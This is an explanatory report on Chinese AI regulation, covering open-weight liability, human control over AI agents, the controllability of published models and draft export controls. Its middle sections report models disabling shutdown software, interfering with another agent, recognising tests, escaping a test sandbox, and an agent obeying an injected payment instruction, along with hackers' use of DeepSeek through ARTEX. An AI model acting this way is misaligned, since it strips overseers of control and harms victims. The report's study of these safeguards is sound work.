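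Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, argued in June 2025 that lawmakers should not copy the rules for closed models. He said open development brings its own safeguards, because outsiders can examine a model, find flaws sooner and publish their research. He would classify open-source AI by risk and divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users. His argument is reasonable for flaws that outsiders want to fix, but weaker for deliberate misuse, since a criminal who finds a useful weakness will not report it. Alibaba publishes Qwen, so it would benefit from lighter rules.

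The main objection is that the developer is often the last party able to do anything about a dangerous model. It can test the model, remove hazardous training data or withhold the weights only before publication. Cheung and Wang report that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this problem at a roundtable convened by a Supreme People's Court tribunal in May 2026. If the person who misused a copy is anonymous or abroad, an exemption for the developer could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

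A conditional reduction would answer much of this objection. Lawmakers could protect developers that tested their models and disclosed the known risks, but not those that ignored an obvious danger. They would then have to decide which tests are sufficient for which models. A student who publishes a small translation model should not need the same evidence as a company that publishes a model able to attack power stations. Zhou and Zhang have supported rules that vary with risk, and other scholars have proposed security reviews or bans for the most sensitive releases.

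Liability also works badly for the largest harms. A company cannot compensate everyone after a catastrophe, and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter a start-up that could go bankrupt anyway. For models that could cause such harm, the decision whether to publish matters much more than who pays afterwards.

Both drafts are unofficial. The Model AI Law came out of an academic research project, and its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions". Cheung and Wang explain that neither the legislature nor the State Council asked for it. Lawmakers may borrow from either draft or ignore both.

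The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but by mid-2026 it had published no official draft, according to Legal 500. The government has moved faster on export controls, so a lab may face a legal barrier to exporting its best model before China has a general domestic rule on publishing it.

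## Which Chinese rules require that a person can stop or overrule an AI agent?

A May 2026 policy document contains China's clearest official demand that people be able to overrule an AI agent, but the document does not bind companies. An agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, so it can pay a bill, while a chatbot can only explain how. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is being developed, but its announcement gave no completion date. The binding rules already in force cover narrower situations.

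### The May 2026 agent policy

The CAC, the planning ministry (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued their Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May 2026. The agencies define agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in a translation published by the newsletter Sinocism. They want safety and control throughout an agent's development and use, and also an "open and shared agent ecosystem".

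The Implementation Opinions carry out the State Council's "AI+" plan, which aims for agents and new smart devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control".

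The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. In that list, the term probably means an agent that misbehaves while running, which is a more ordinary problem than the AI takeover TC260 described in 2024.

The agencies want better tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour. For example, if an agent started deleting a company's customer records, monitoring software could detect the deletions, an employee could pause the task, the system could block the agent's access to the database, and the company could restore the records from a backup.

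The Straits Times reports that the policy requires developers to improve these four abilities, but the Chinese text is weaker. The passage appears under the development of software tools for agents, and it does not specify who must build or install the tools.

The user's final say comes in a separate part of the policy. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes three kinds of decision:

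- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation;
- decisions that an agent may make autonomously.

Users have a right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to keep ultimate control over them. For example, a user might personally decide whether to sell a flat, but authorise an agent to book a train ticket and let it sort email by itself. Geopolitechs compares this approach to European discussions of "meaningful human control".

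The right to know is useful only if the user finds out in time. Someone can move a misfiled email back to the inbox, but may never recover money that an agent has sent to a stranger. This part of the policy gives the final say to the user, who is not always the person at risk. If someone tells an agent to send thousands of fraudulent messages, it gives the recipients no say.

### Whether the policy is binding

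Sources disagree about what kind of document this is. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes rules that "mandate human oversight". The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "implementation guidelines". Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes high-level opinions that prepare for regulation. Chinese lawyers writing on the legal commentary site Mondaq call the document the "new agent rules" for short but acknowledge that it is a policy document.

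Trivium and the lawyers are right about the May policy's legal force. Implementation opinions direct the work of government bodies, whereas the 2023 measures on generative AI bind companies. A company that gives users no final say over its agent does not break the law merely by ignoring the May policy, though doing so might violate another law.

The policy announces stricter future rules. City News Service reports that sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. A provider could not enforce a recall of copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

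The Party's cyberspace commission has since issued an informatisation plan for 2026–2030. Zhao Jingwu wrote in Legal Daily in December that the plan calls for better assessment and filing for agents, models that run on users' devices, and human-like AI services.

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a binding statute, lets people refuse a decision that an organisation makes about them solely by automated means, if it has a major impact on their rights. A bank customer might use this right when software rejects a loan application. The right is much less useful to someone who wants to stop an agent halfway through a task.

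### Human approval under Framework 3.0

Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, gives agents their own risk category and appendix. Wen Yuheng told state television that what agents do online now has consequences in the physical world. TC260 warns that an agent may have excessive permissions, misunderstand what its user wants, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on false information in its memory.

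The appendix treats an agent rather like an employee, according to OhmyNews. The organisation gives it an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, the organisation withdraws its credentials and shuts down any processes still running.

On this account, the need for approval depends on the operation. A hospital could let an agent look up appointments freely but require a doctor's approval before it changes a prescription. The framework's five risk levels are in a separate appendix on AI systems in general, so they are not levels of agent autonomy.

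Two other schemes do assign levels to agents, but neither is a government rule. Xinhua reported in June that its website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, had published a guide with five levels. The levels measure how well an assistant is protected, so level 5 is the most secure, whereas the top level in TC260's scheme is the most dangerous. In financial services, the guide calls for human review of every operation involving funds.

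The lawyers on Mondaq suggest four levels based on what an agent can do, from reading documents to making automatic payments or medical recommendations.

| Scheme | What it distinguishes | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent policy of May 2026 | Three kinds of decision | The user decides, authorises the agent, or can overrule it |
| Agent appendix of Framework 3.0 | High-risk operations | A person approves them |
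| Guide by Xinhua's website and CAICT | Five levels of security | A person reviews dangerous operations and, in finance, those involving funds |
| Lawyers' proposal | Four levels of agent | Spot checks for low risks; advance approval, review by two people or manual execution for high ones |

An approval requirement works only if the agent cannot avoid it. Another article on Mondaq explains that telling a model to "ask first" is not enough, because the model may lose track of the instruction during a long task or be manipulated by a malicious web page. A safer design puts the check in the software that controls the agent's tools. That software holds the request, shows it to the right person and does not act until that person agrees.

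This design also deals better with the models TC260 described in September, which had disabled their own shutdown scripts. But employees who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions a day will start clicking "yes" without reading, so the lawyers recommend requiring approval only for actions with serious consequences.

### The mandatory agent standard

The planned standard is called *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*. Xinhua reported on 28 July that the Standardization Administration had approved the project and put the central cyberspace office, the Party side of the CAC, in charge. China Mobile is leading the drafting with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT).

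The planned requirements are to cover agent products and services for the public, and to address information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools, and agents that depart from what the user intended. They are supposed to make general safety principles testable in a laboratory, which would give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access.

This could make human control much more concrete. Possible tests include ordering an agent to stop during a purchase and checking whether it does, or refusing a payment and checking whether the agent can still make it. However, Xinhua's report doesn't mention a stop control or the user's final say, and it gives no date for a draft or the finished standard.

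The authorities have moved faster on identifying agents. In June they published seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that the market regulator plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time, and that standards on auditing agents and on transactions between them are being prepared. An identity code would help investigators trace a payment to the agent's owner, but it would not stop the payment.

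In November, CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin and others launched a pact on agents, with 20 founding organisations. They promised to develop risk assessment, monitoring, control of agents' behaviour and circuit breakers, according to Science and Technology Daily. Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun said his company's approach lets people monitor an agent, intervene and stop it, and automatically blocks dangerous operations. The pact is voluntary, but Tencent and Ant run China's two largest mobile payment services and can refuse to work with agents they consider unsafe.

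### Human-like AI services and ethics review

The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, are more relevant to digital companions than to agents that do office work. Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees the same principle in these rules, the agent policy and the ethics-review rules: AI should "assist people, not harm, deceive or exploit them".

The CAC's public draft of December 2025 would have required a member of the provider's staff to take over a companion chatbot's conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact if the user threatened suicide or self-harm. If the final version kept this duty, it lets the provider step in to protect the user, but it does not give users a general right to overrule an agent. An agent that pays bills without imitating a human personality would probably fall outside the rules.

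The ethics-review rules that MIIT and nine other bodies issued in March 2026 cover a wider range of AI work. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether a system is controllable and trustworthy and whether someone can trace responsibility for what it does. A review committee could therefore object to an agent that nobody can stop.

However, the committee reviews a project as a whole. It might let a hospital use an agent to reorder medicines, but it will not be watching if the agent orders ten thousand boxes instead of ten. To make the review useful, the lawyers on Mondaq advise companies to turn the committee's conclusions into approval points in the software, though they do not present this as a legal duty.

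### An agent that makes payments

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model and uses it to build an app that pays household bills for the Chinese public. A user asks the app to pay a 300-yuan electricity bill. The bill contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send 30,000 yuan to another account, and the model follows it.

The model can only propose the transfer. The start-up's software sends it to the payment service, so the start-up can make the app wait until the user approves the amount and recipient. The start-up can do this without help from the lab that trained the model, so open weights do not prevent a responsible provider from giving users the final decision.

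The table shows which duties and recommendations would apply. The private user in the last column runs the same agent at home and shares it with nobody.

| Measure | Legal force | Start-up | Model developer | Private user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and filing of a public AI service | Binding | Yes | Only for its own services | No |
| Ethics review | Binding, on trial | Possibly | Possibly, for its research and development | No |
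| User's final say over autonomous decisions | Policy | Expected | Only if it offers an agent | The user already controls the agent |
| Human approval of high-risk operations | Guidance | Recommended | Only if it runs an agent | No one to check |
| Mandatory agent standard | In preparation | Yes, once in force | Only if it offers a public agent | Probably not |

The start-up would bear most of the responsibility, but the two measures that deal directly with overruling an agent are a policy and guidance. Until the mandatory standard takes effect, the start-up's strongest reason to ask for approval may be the risk of having to compensate users.

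The law on who bears the loss is unsettled. A commentary in Yicai, a business newspaper, argues that what an agent does in a user's account should count as the user's own act if the user authorised it. It bases this on the Civil Code's rules on representatives, though it does not treat the agent as a legal person. It also cites an August 2026 ruling by a US appeals court that a shopper using Perplexity's agent was the one accessing Amazon's site.

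The user in this example authorised 300 yuan, so the argument would not make them responsible for the other 29,700. The commentary acknowledges that a broad instruction such as "deal with my bills" would be harder to interpret. A record of the user's approval would help settle the dispute as well as prevent the mistake.

The lab that published the model has few duties in this case. An ethics committee might have reviewed its research, but the agent measures do not require the lab to test, before publishing the weights, whether the model stops when told to. If the model tends not to stop, the start-up has to retrain it or build controls around it.

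None of the agent-specific measures effectively covers private users. These users can close the program, disconnect the computer or withdraw the agent's access to their bank account, and they may see no need for an approval step. Nobody else has a duty to supervise the agent if it begins sending money while the user is asleep.

The bank or payment company can still refuse a suspicious transfer. If identity codes become mandatory, it might also turn away agents without one, so the rules would affect even agents running on private computers. But these checks work only when the agent needs a service that someone else controls. Zhao Jingwu warns that agents can scan for security flaws and guess passwords nonstop, while defenders still depend on human labour. An agent doing that from a private computer would not need a payment company's approval.

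## Can a model stay under human control once its weights are published?

Whoever runs a published model can control their own copy, but nobody can control every copy. The developer can no longer correct, monitor or withdraw the model, though cloud companies and users take over some of these functions. Whether that is enough depends on where the danger comes from. An off switch doesn't protect against a hacker who runs the model, because the hacker controls the switch. It is more useful when the model itself misbehaves, since most people running it would want to stop it.

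So far, there is much more evidence of people misusing Chinese models than of the models escaping anyone's control.

### Who controls a published model

Controlling an AI system involves at least five functions. The table lists who can perform each one when the developer hosts the model, when another company hosts it, and when someone runs a private copy.

| Function | Served by the developer | Hosted by another firm | Run privately |
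|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a running system | Developer; users can stop their own tasks | Host; users can stop their own tasks | The person running it |
| Correcting the model | Developer, for all users at once | Host, for its own customers | The person running it, with enough skill and hardware |
| Monitoring use | Developer | Host | Only the person running it |
| Withdrawing access | Developer | Host | Nobody |
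| Keeping safeguards in place | Developer | Host, which can also remove them | The person running it, who can also remove them |

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot regain the control it loses, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute.

A host can log requests, block customers and filter answers much as the developer would, but each host makes its own choices. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3 and published its logs, found that some of its refusal results reflected the hosting provider's behaviour as well as the model's. Its measures of misaligned behaviour also differed several-fold between two configurations. Customers of different hosts could therefore use the same weights with quite different safeguards.

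Corrections also spread unevenly. When a developer publishes a better version, hosts will probably switch to it to avoid losing customers, but a clinic that installed its copy two years ago may never hear of it. But the clinic can retrain its copy if the developer refuses to act or goes out of business.

Withdrawing a published model achieves much less than closing an online service. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was withdrawn because it could produce child sexual abuse material but still circulates widely.

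### What the government tests found

Most of the public testing of dangerous abilities in Chinese open-weight models concerns hacking. AISI estimates how far open models lag by finding older closed models that perform about as well. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that normally need an expert with ten years' experience.

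Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

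The estimate is only approximate. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

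The closed models in this comparison date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not predict whether or when open models will make the same jumps.

Kimi K3 had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. The two institutes tested K3 on the same simulated network and on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some of the detailed scores.

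| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model achieved the most serious kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for hacking, but well behind the leading American models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A real company might be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and its designers had built in a path for the attacker.

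These results are preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and its overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench. To measure the American models' full ability, the institutes also switched off their safeguards, which are on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a hacker using the public versions, the gap between K3 and the American models may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

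### How hackers have used DeepSeek

On 29 October, the American security company CrowdStrike reported a large hacking campaign by a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA. According to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model with ARTEX, an open-source program that gives language models hacking tools but contains no model of its own.

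The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American firms in the semiconductor, defence and nuclear sectors.

The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that hackers had been active inside nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when they look serious. But Microsoft and Google also found hackers using ARTEX.

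A person directed the campaign, giving the agents instructions in Chinese. AI mainly added speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that hacking by hand typically involved up to 40 commands an hour, compared with more than 1,500 at times with ARTEX. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, a Google researcher said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. On this evidence, the AI did what its operator wanted, so a rule that AI must always remain under human control would not have helped the foreign ministries.

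It is also unclear how much open weights contributed, because neither iTnews nor The Vanguard USA reports whether the group ran DeepSeek's weights itself or bought access from a company. In another investigation, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an attacker using DeepSeek and Qwen through their developers' own APIs. Such misuse doesn't depend on published weights, and the developer can still monitor the customer and close the account.

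The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that Chinese hackers also used closed American models in attacks, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code. Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said that Western models are highly sought after but take much more effort to misuse.

ARTEX shows how hard it is to recall published code. Its developer took the code offline on 8 October because it was being abused, more than a week before VAPOR PANDA began its campaign. Copies kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

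### When the model causes the harm

Loss of control is a different problem, because the person running the model usually wants to stop the harm. But they can do so only if the model can be stopped, and recent tests give some reason for concern.

In October, the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program despite being told not to interfere.

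V4.1 Flash did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several tests, but it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Fangcun's results are useful partly because Fangcun is a Chinese group that received no money or special access from DeepSeek.

The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that a simple instruction can help a great deal. A developer that serves the model can add the instruction to every request, but some people who run their own copies won't know they need it. They can also put a stop control outside the model or turn off the computer. That should be enough for an agent on one machine, but it is less reliable if the agent has already started tasks on other companies' systems.

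Kimi K3 escaped from AISI's test environment and gained access to outside information, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. It did not try to break into other companies' websites. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that American models had gone on to hack outside institutions in similar incidents.

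Keeping weights private therefore does not prevent loss of control, but it lets one company stop the systems it serves and correct the model for everyone. If an open model has a fault, thousands of people with very different levels of skill may be running agents that share it. A closed model that escaped would need a copy of its private weights to continue elsewhere, whereas an open model's weights are already available to download. Escape is a speculative scenario, but it is the one in which publication would make loss of control much harder to reverse.

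### The case for openness

Open weights can also help people keep AI under control. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, after more restricted American models had proved less useful. The Decoder also reports that the company used open-weight models in its defence, but does not name them.

A defender who uses a model to investigate an attack has to show it what the attacker did. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may not distinguish the defender from the attacker, and may refuse both. Running a model privately also keeps information about a company's weaknesses inside the company. In this case, safeguards seem to have hindered people dealing with escaped AI agents, and a less restricted Chinese model helped them.

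This is only one incident, and there are other ways to help defenders. An American company could give trusted security teams a less restricted version of its model. But the teams would have to arrange access before the emergency, and the company could still turn them down. A hospital in a country that Washington distrusts might not get access.

Openness also lets outsiders inspect a model. AISI acknowledges that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require the weights. Anyone can check Anzen's audit of K3 against its public logs. If outsiders find a fault, they can repair their own copies without waiting for Moonshot.

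Inspection has limits, though. Researchers can't tell what a model will do by reading its weights, as they often can by reading the code of ordinary software. Anzen found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests harder to trust. Repairs also reach only the people who install them.

Nobody can cut off users who have their own copies of a model. By contrast, Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so a Chinese company that had built its products on Claude would have had to rebuild them on another model.

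Another question is which humans should be in control. If all the most capable models were closed, a handful of companies would decide who could use them and for what. Even if those companies and the governments that regulate them made sensible decisions, they could still hold a worrying amount of power. Published weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries make some of these decisions themselves. They also give hackers more power, and they spread power less widely than they appear to when only large cloud companies can afford to run the best open models.

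For most models, these benefits probably outweigh the risks, because a model that can do little harm needs little central control. The case for publishing weights is weaker for models that could help someone attack a power grid. One argument that China can safely publish even its most capable models is that attackers can't afford to run them. Another is that China will see the dangers coming because American companies are ahead.

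### Does expensive hardware keep attackers out?

TeamT5's experience partly supports the Zhipu engineer's argument that few people have the hardware for the largest models. The firm told Bloomberg that it had not yet recorded an attack involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

The argument assumes that attackers need the largest models and have to run them on their own machines. The evidence from 2026 goes against both assumptions.

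Attackers have done a lot with cheaper models. TeamT5 says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, and that DeepSeek is their favourite. The FBI found that DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models dominate among ARTEX users. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* describes four other hacking groups that used both open and closed models between May and August, almost always older versions. These groups exploited common weaknesses that their victims could have fixed, so they had little need for the best models.

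Nor do attackers have to buy the hardware. AISI estimated what one attempt at its simulated network would cost at the developers' advertised prices, if the model used 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes):

- about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6;
- $46 for GLM-5.2;
- $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In one real intrusion, VAPOR PANDA's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $17 at the V4-Pro rate. This is a rough estimate, because the group may have used another version of DeepSeek and prices depend on the type of token. But a state-backed group could easily afford even a hundred times that amount.

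Some attackers don't pay for the AI models they use. Amazon found a campaign in which hackers used stolen credentials to pay for models, then used the models to look for more credentials.

The hardware argument is still partly right. Attackers who can't run K3 themselves have to use a host, which can monitor them and close their accounts. Publishing a very large model is therefore less risky than publishing a small one with the same abilities. This protection would disappear if hosts didn't look for abuse, or if developers fitted K3's abilities into a model that runs on a few ordinary servers. It also does little against governments, which can afford their own data centres.

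### Does being behind make openness safer?

Webster suggested that China's lag behind the United States gives Beijing time to block dangerous releases. AISI sees the same lag as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models before open models catch up.

The release of Kimi K3 fits this argument fairly well. After the jumps in April, testers knew which abilities to look for, and in July they found that K3 lacked the most serious one. Moonshot also waited 11 days after launching K3 to upload its weights, long enough for the British and American institutes to publish a first assessment. However, there is no evidence that Moonshot or the Chinese government made the upload conditional on the result.

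The argument assumes that American companies will find the danger and tell others about it, and that Chinese developers will then test their own models and act before publishing them. It also assumes they will have enough time. Four months may be plenty to stop one release, but very little for every hospital and power company to repair its software. AISI measured the lag only for hacking, so it may be shorter or longer for biological weapons or manipulation.

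Safety testing by Chinese developers has been hard to verify. In December 2025, Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in DeepSeek's documentation for its V3.2 model. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for about 31 of them (3.6%), according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Companies may test models without publishing the results.

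DeepSeek adopted a more systematic policy on 3 December 2026. Under it, permission to offer a model online does not include permission to publish the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek plans to test models without its online service's protections, which is closer to what a user of the weights would have. It will assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control separately, so a model that trails in general rankings could still face restrictions in one area.

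The policy has three levels, which Inc. Russia describes as follows:

- A model that is weaker than the best open models in an area can go online for download after the required checks.
- A model that matches or beats the best open models, but not the best closed ones, needs further assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- A model that matches or beats the best closed models in a dangerous area needs evidence of a sufficient safety margin before DeepSeek publishes its weights.

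This makes something close to the follower argument a company rule, and it is clearly better than publishing first and testing later. But DeepSeek judges its own models, and the levels depend on what competitors have done. If another company published a dangerous model, DeepSeek could place a slightly weaker one in the lowest level. A model weaker than the best closed ones can also be too dangerous to publish, because closed models come with monitoring and account controls that published weights lack.

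Another weakness of the follower argument is that a model can become more dangerous after its release. Hackers have used ARTEX since at least August 2026, and it works with models that companies had already released. American developers might miss such a danger when they test a new model, because it comes partly from tools that others build later. By the time Chinese officials learned of it, the weights could have been public for months.

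## How would China's proposed export controls limit open-weight releases?

China's proposed export controls would probably stop few open-weight releases, at least at first. Under the draft of October 2026, a company would need a licence to send the weights of its most advanced models abroad. But the Ministry of Commerce promises automatic licences for open source, and models that are already public would stay outside the controls. The main change would be a legal checkpoint before publication, which the rules on generative AI do not give the government. The ministry has not explained whether it could use that checkpoint to block a release.

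### From scholars' tiers to the ministry's list

Before the ministry acted, Chinese scholars had proposed restricting models according to how dangerous they are. At the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing suggested three tiers, under which companies could publish ordinary models freely, would need a security review for more capable ones, and could not publish the most sensitive ones at all. Huang Li suggested that officials keep a negative list of what companies may not freely publish and leave everything else unrestricted.

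A negative list is simpler to follow because a company only has to check whether its model is on it. Tiers allow options between free release and a ban, but someone has to assign each new model to a tier.

China's export catalogue already bans companies from exporting the technologies on its prohibited list and requires licences for those on its restricted list, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* explains. Companies can export anything else without a licence. The current edition, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), dates from July 2025, when the ministry added battery technology. The ministry could therefore use the catalogue to set tiers for AI without waiting for an AI law. There is no evidence that it took the idea of tiers from Chen or Huang.

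The two scholars were concerned with publication, but the catalogue covers exports. A lab that let only people in China download its weights would not need an export licence, however dangerous the model. Chinese labs publish for the whole world, so this makes little difference for now.

On 21 July, two weeks after Reuters revealed the ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which summarises the same report, says the talks covered models, training data and chip designs. The October draft included all three. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights less than a week after the Financial Times report, so the talks evidently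 did not lead the ministry to hold that release back.

### What Announcement No. 48 contains

In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026 and open for comment until 15 November, the commerce and science ministries propose adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three of these concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ministries would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict exports of the other 17.

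Akin lists the AI technologies that no company could export:

- tools that use AI to write malicious code and disguise it, if they meet certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- high-performance agents for use in such sensitive systems;
- models offered as services after training on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category of data;
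- certain systems for detecting faked content in data that crosses China's borders.

The longer restricted list includes AI tools that find security flaws, some agent technologies, chip designs, software for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and the core technology of the most advanced models. Besides weights, Jincheng Tongda & Neal mention important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster as core technology. An engineer who emailed a training method to a foreign partner could therefore be exporting restricted technology without sending a model.

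For now, only the duty to register is in force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, authorise its use abroad, or let it come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can require registration in other situations. The duty also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October.

In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that under the change-of-control trigger, future deals of this kind would require an export licence even if the company had moved abroad.

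It is less clear whether publishing weights requires registration. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example of authorising use abroad, and an open-weight licence authorises anyone in the world to use the model. A cautious lab would therefore register a new model that met one of the thresholds. But the registration form seems designed for ordinary deals. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), exporters must give details of the recipient, destination, use and expected price. An open release has no specific recipient or destination, and its price is usually zero.

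The form includes a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group. Companies have to judge for themselves whether the controls cover them.

### Which models cross the thresholds

A model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk compared the first two with estimates from Epoch AI as of 20 October 2026.

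| Threshold | Chinese models that met it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None; the largest used about 2×10^25 | Misses capable models that were cheap to train |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | A lab can design a model just below the limit |
| World top ten when exported | Depends on the ranking | No ranking body named |

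The first threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The same number has appeared in American rules since 2023. The threshold would not have affected any Chinese model so far, since the largest training runs used only about a fifth as many operations.

The parameter threshold suits Chinese models better than a threshold of 10^26 operations. Many Chinese labs use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of a very large model works on each request. This saves computation, so a model can have trillions of parameters and still fall far below 10^26 operations. The parameter threshold will probably cover more models over time. DeepSeek and Zhipu already have models near or above one trillion parameters, and The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion.

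The top-ten threshold is the vaguest. A model can qualify on overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, among other measures. "Mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, judge which models qualify, and they often disagree.

The global-use measure could affect models that are popular mainly because they are cheap. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Several could be in a top ten for use without being especially dangerous. A model's status could also change from week to week, because it depends on the model's rank at the time of export.

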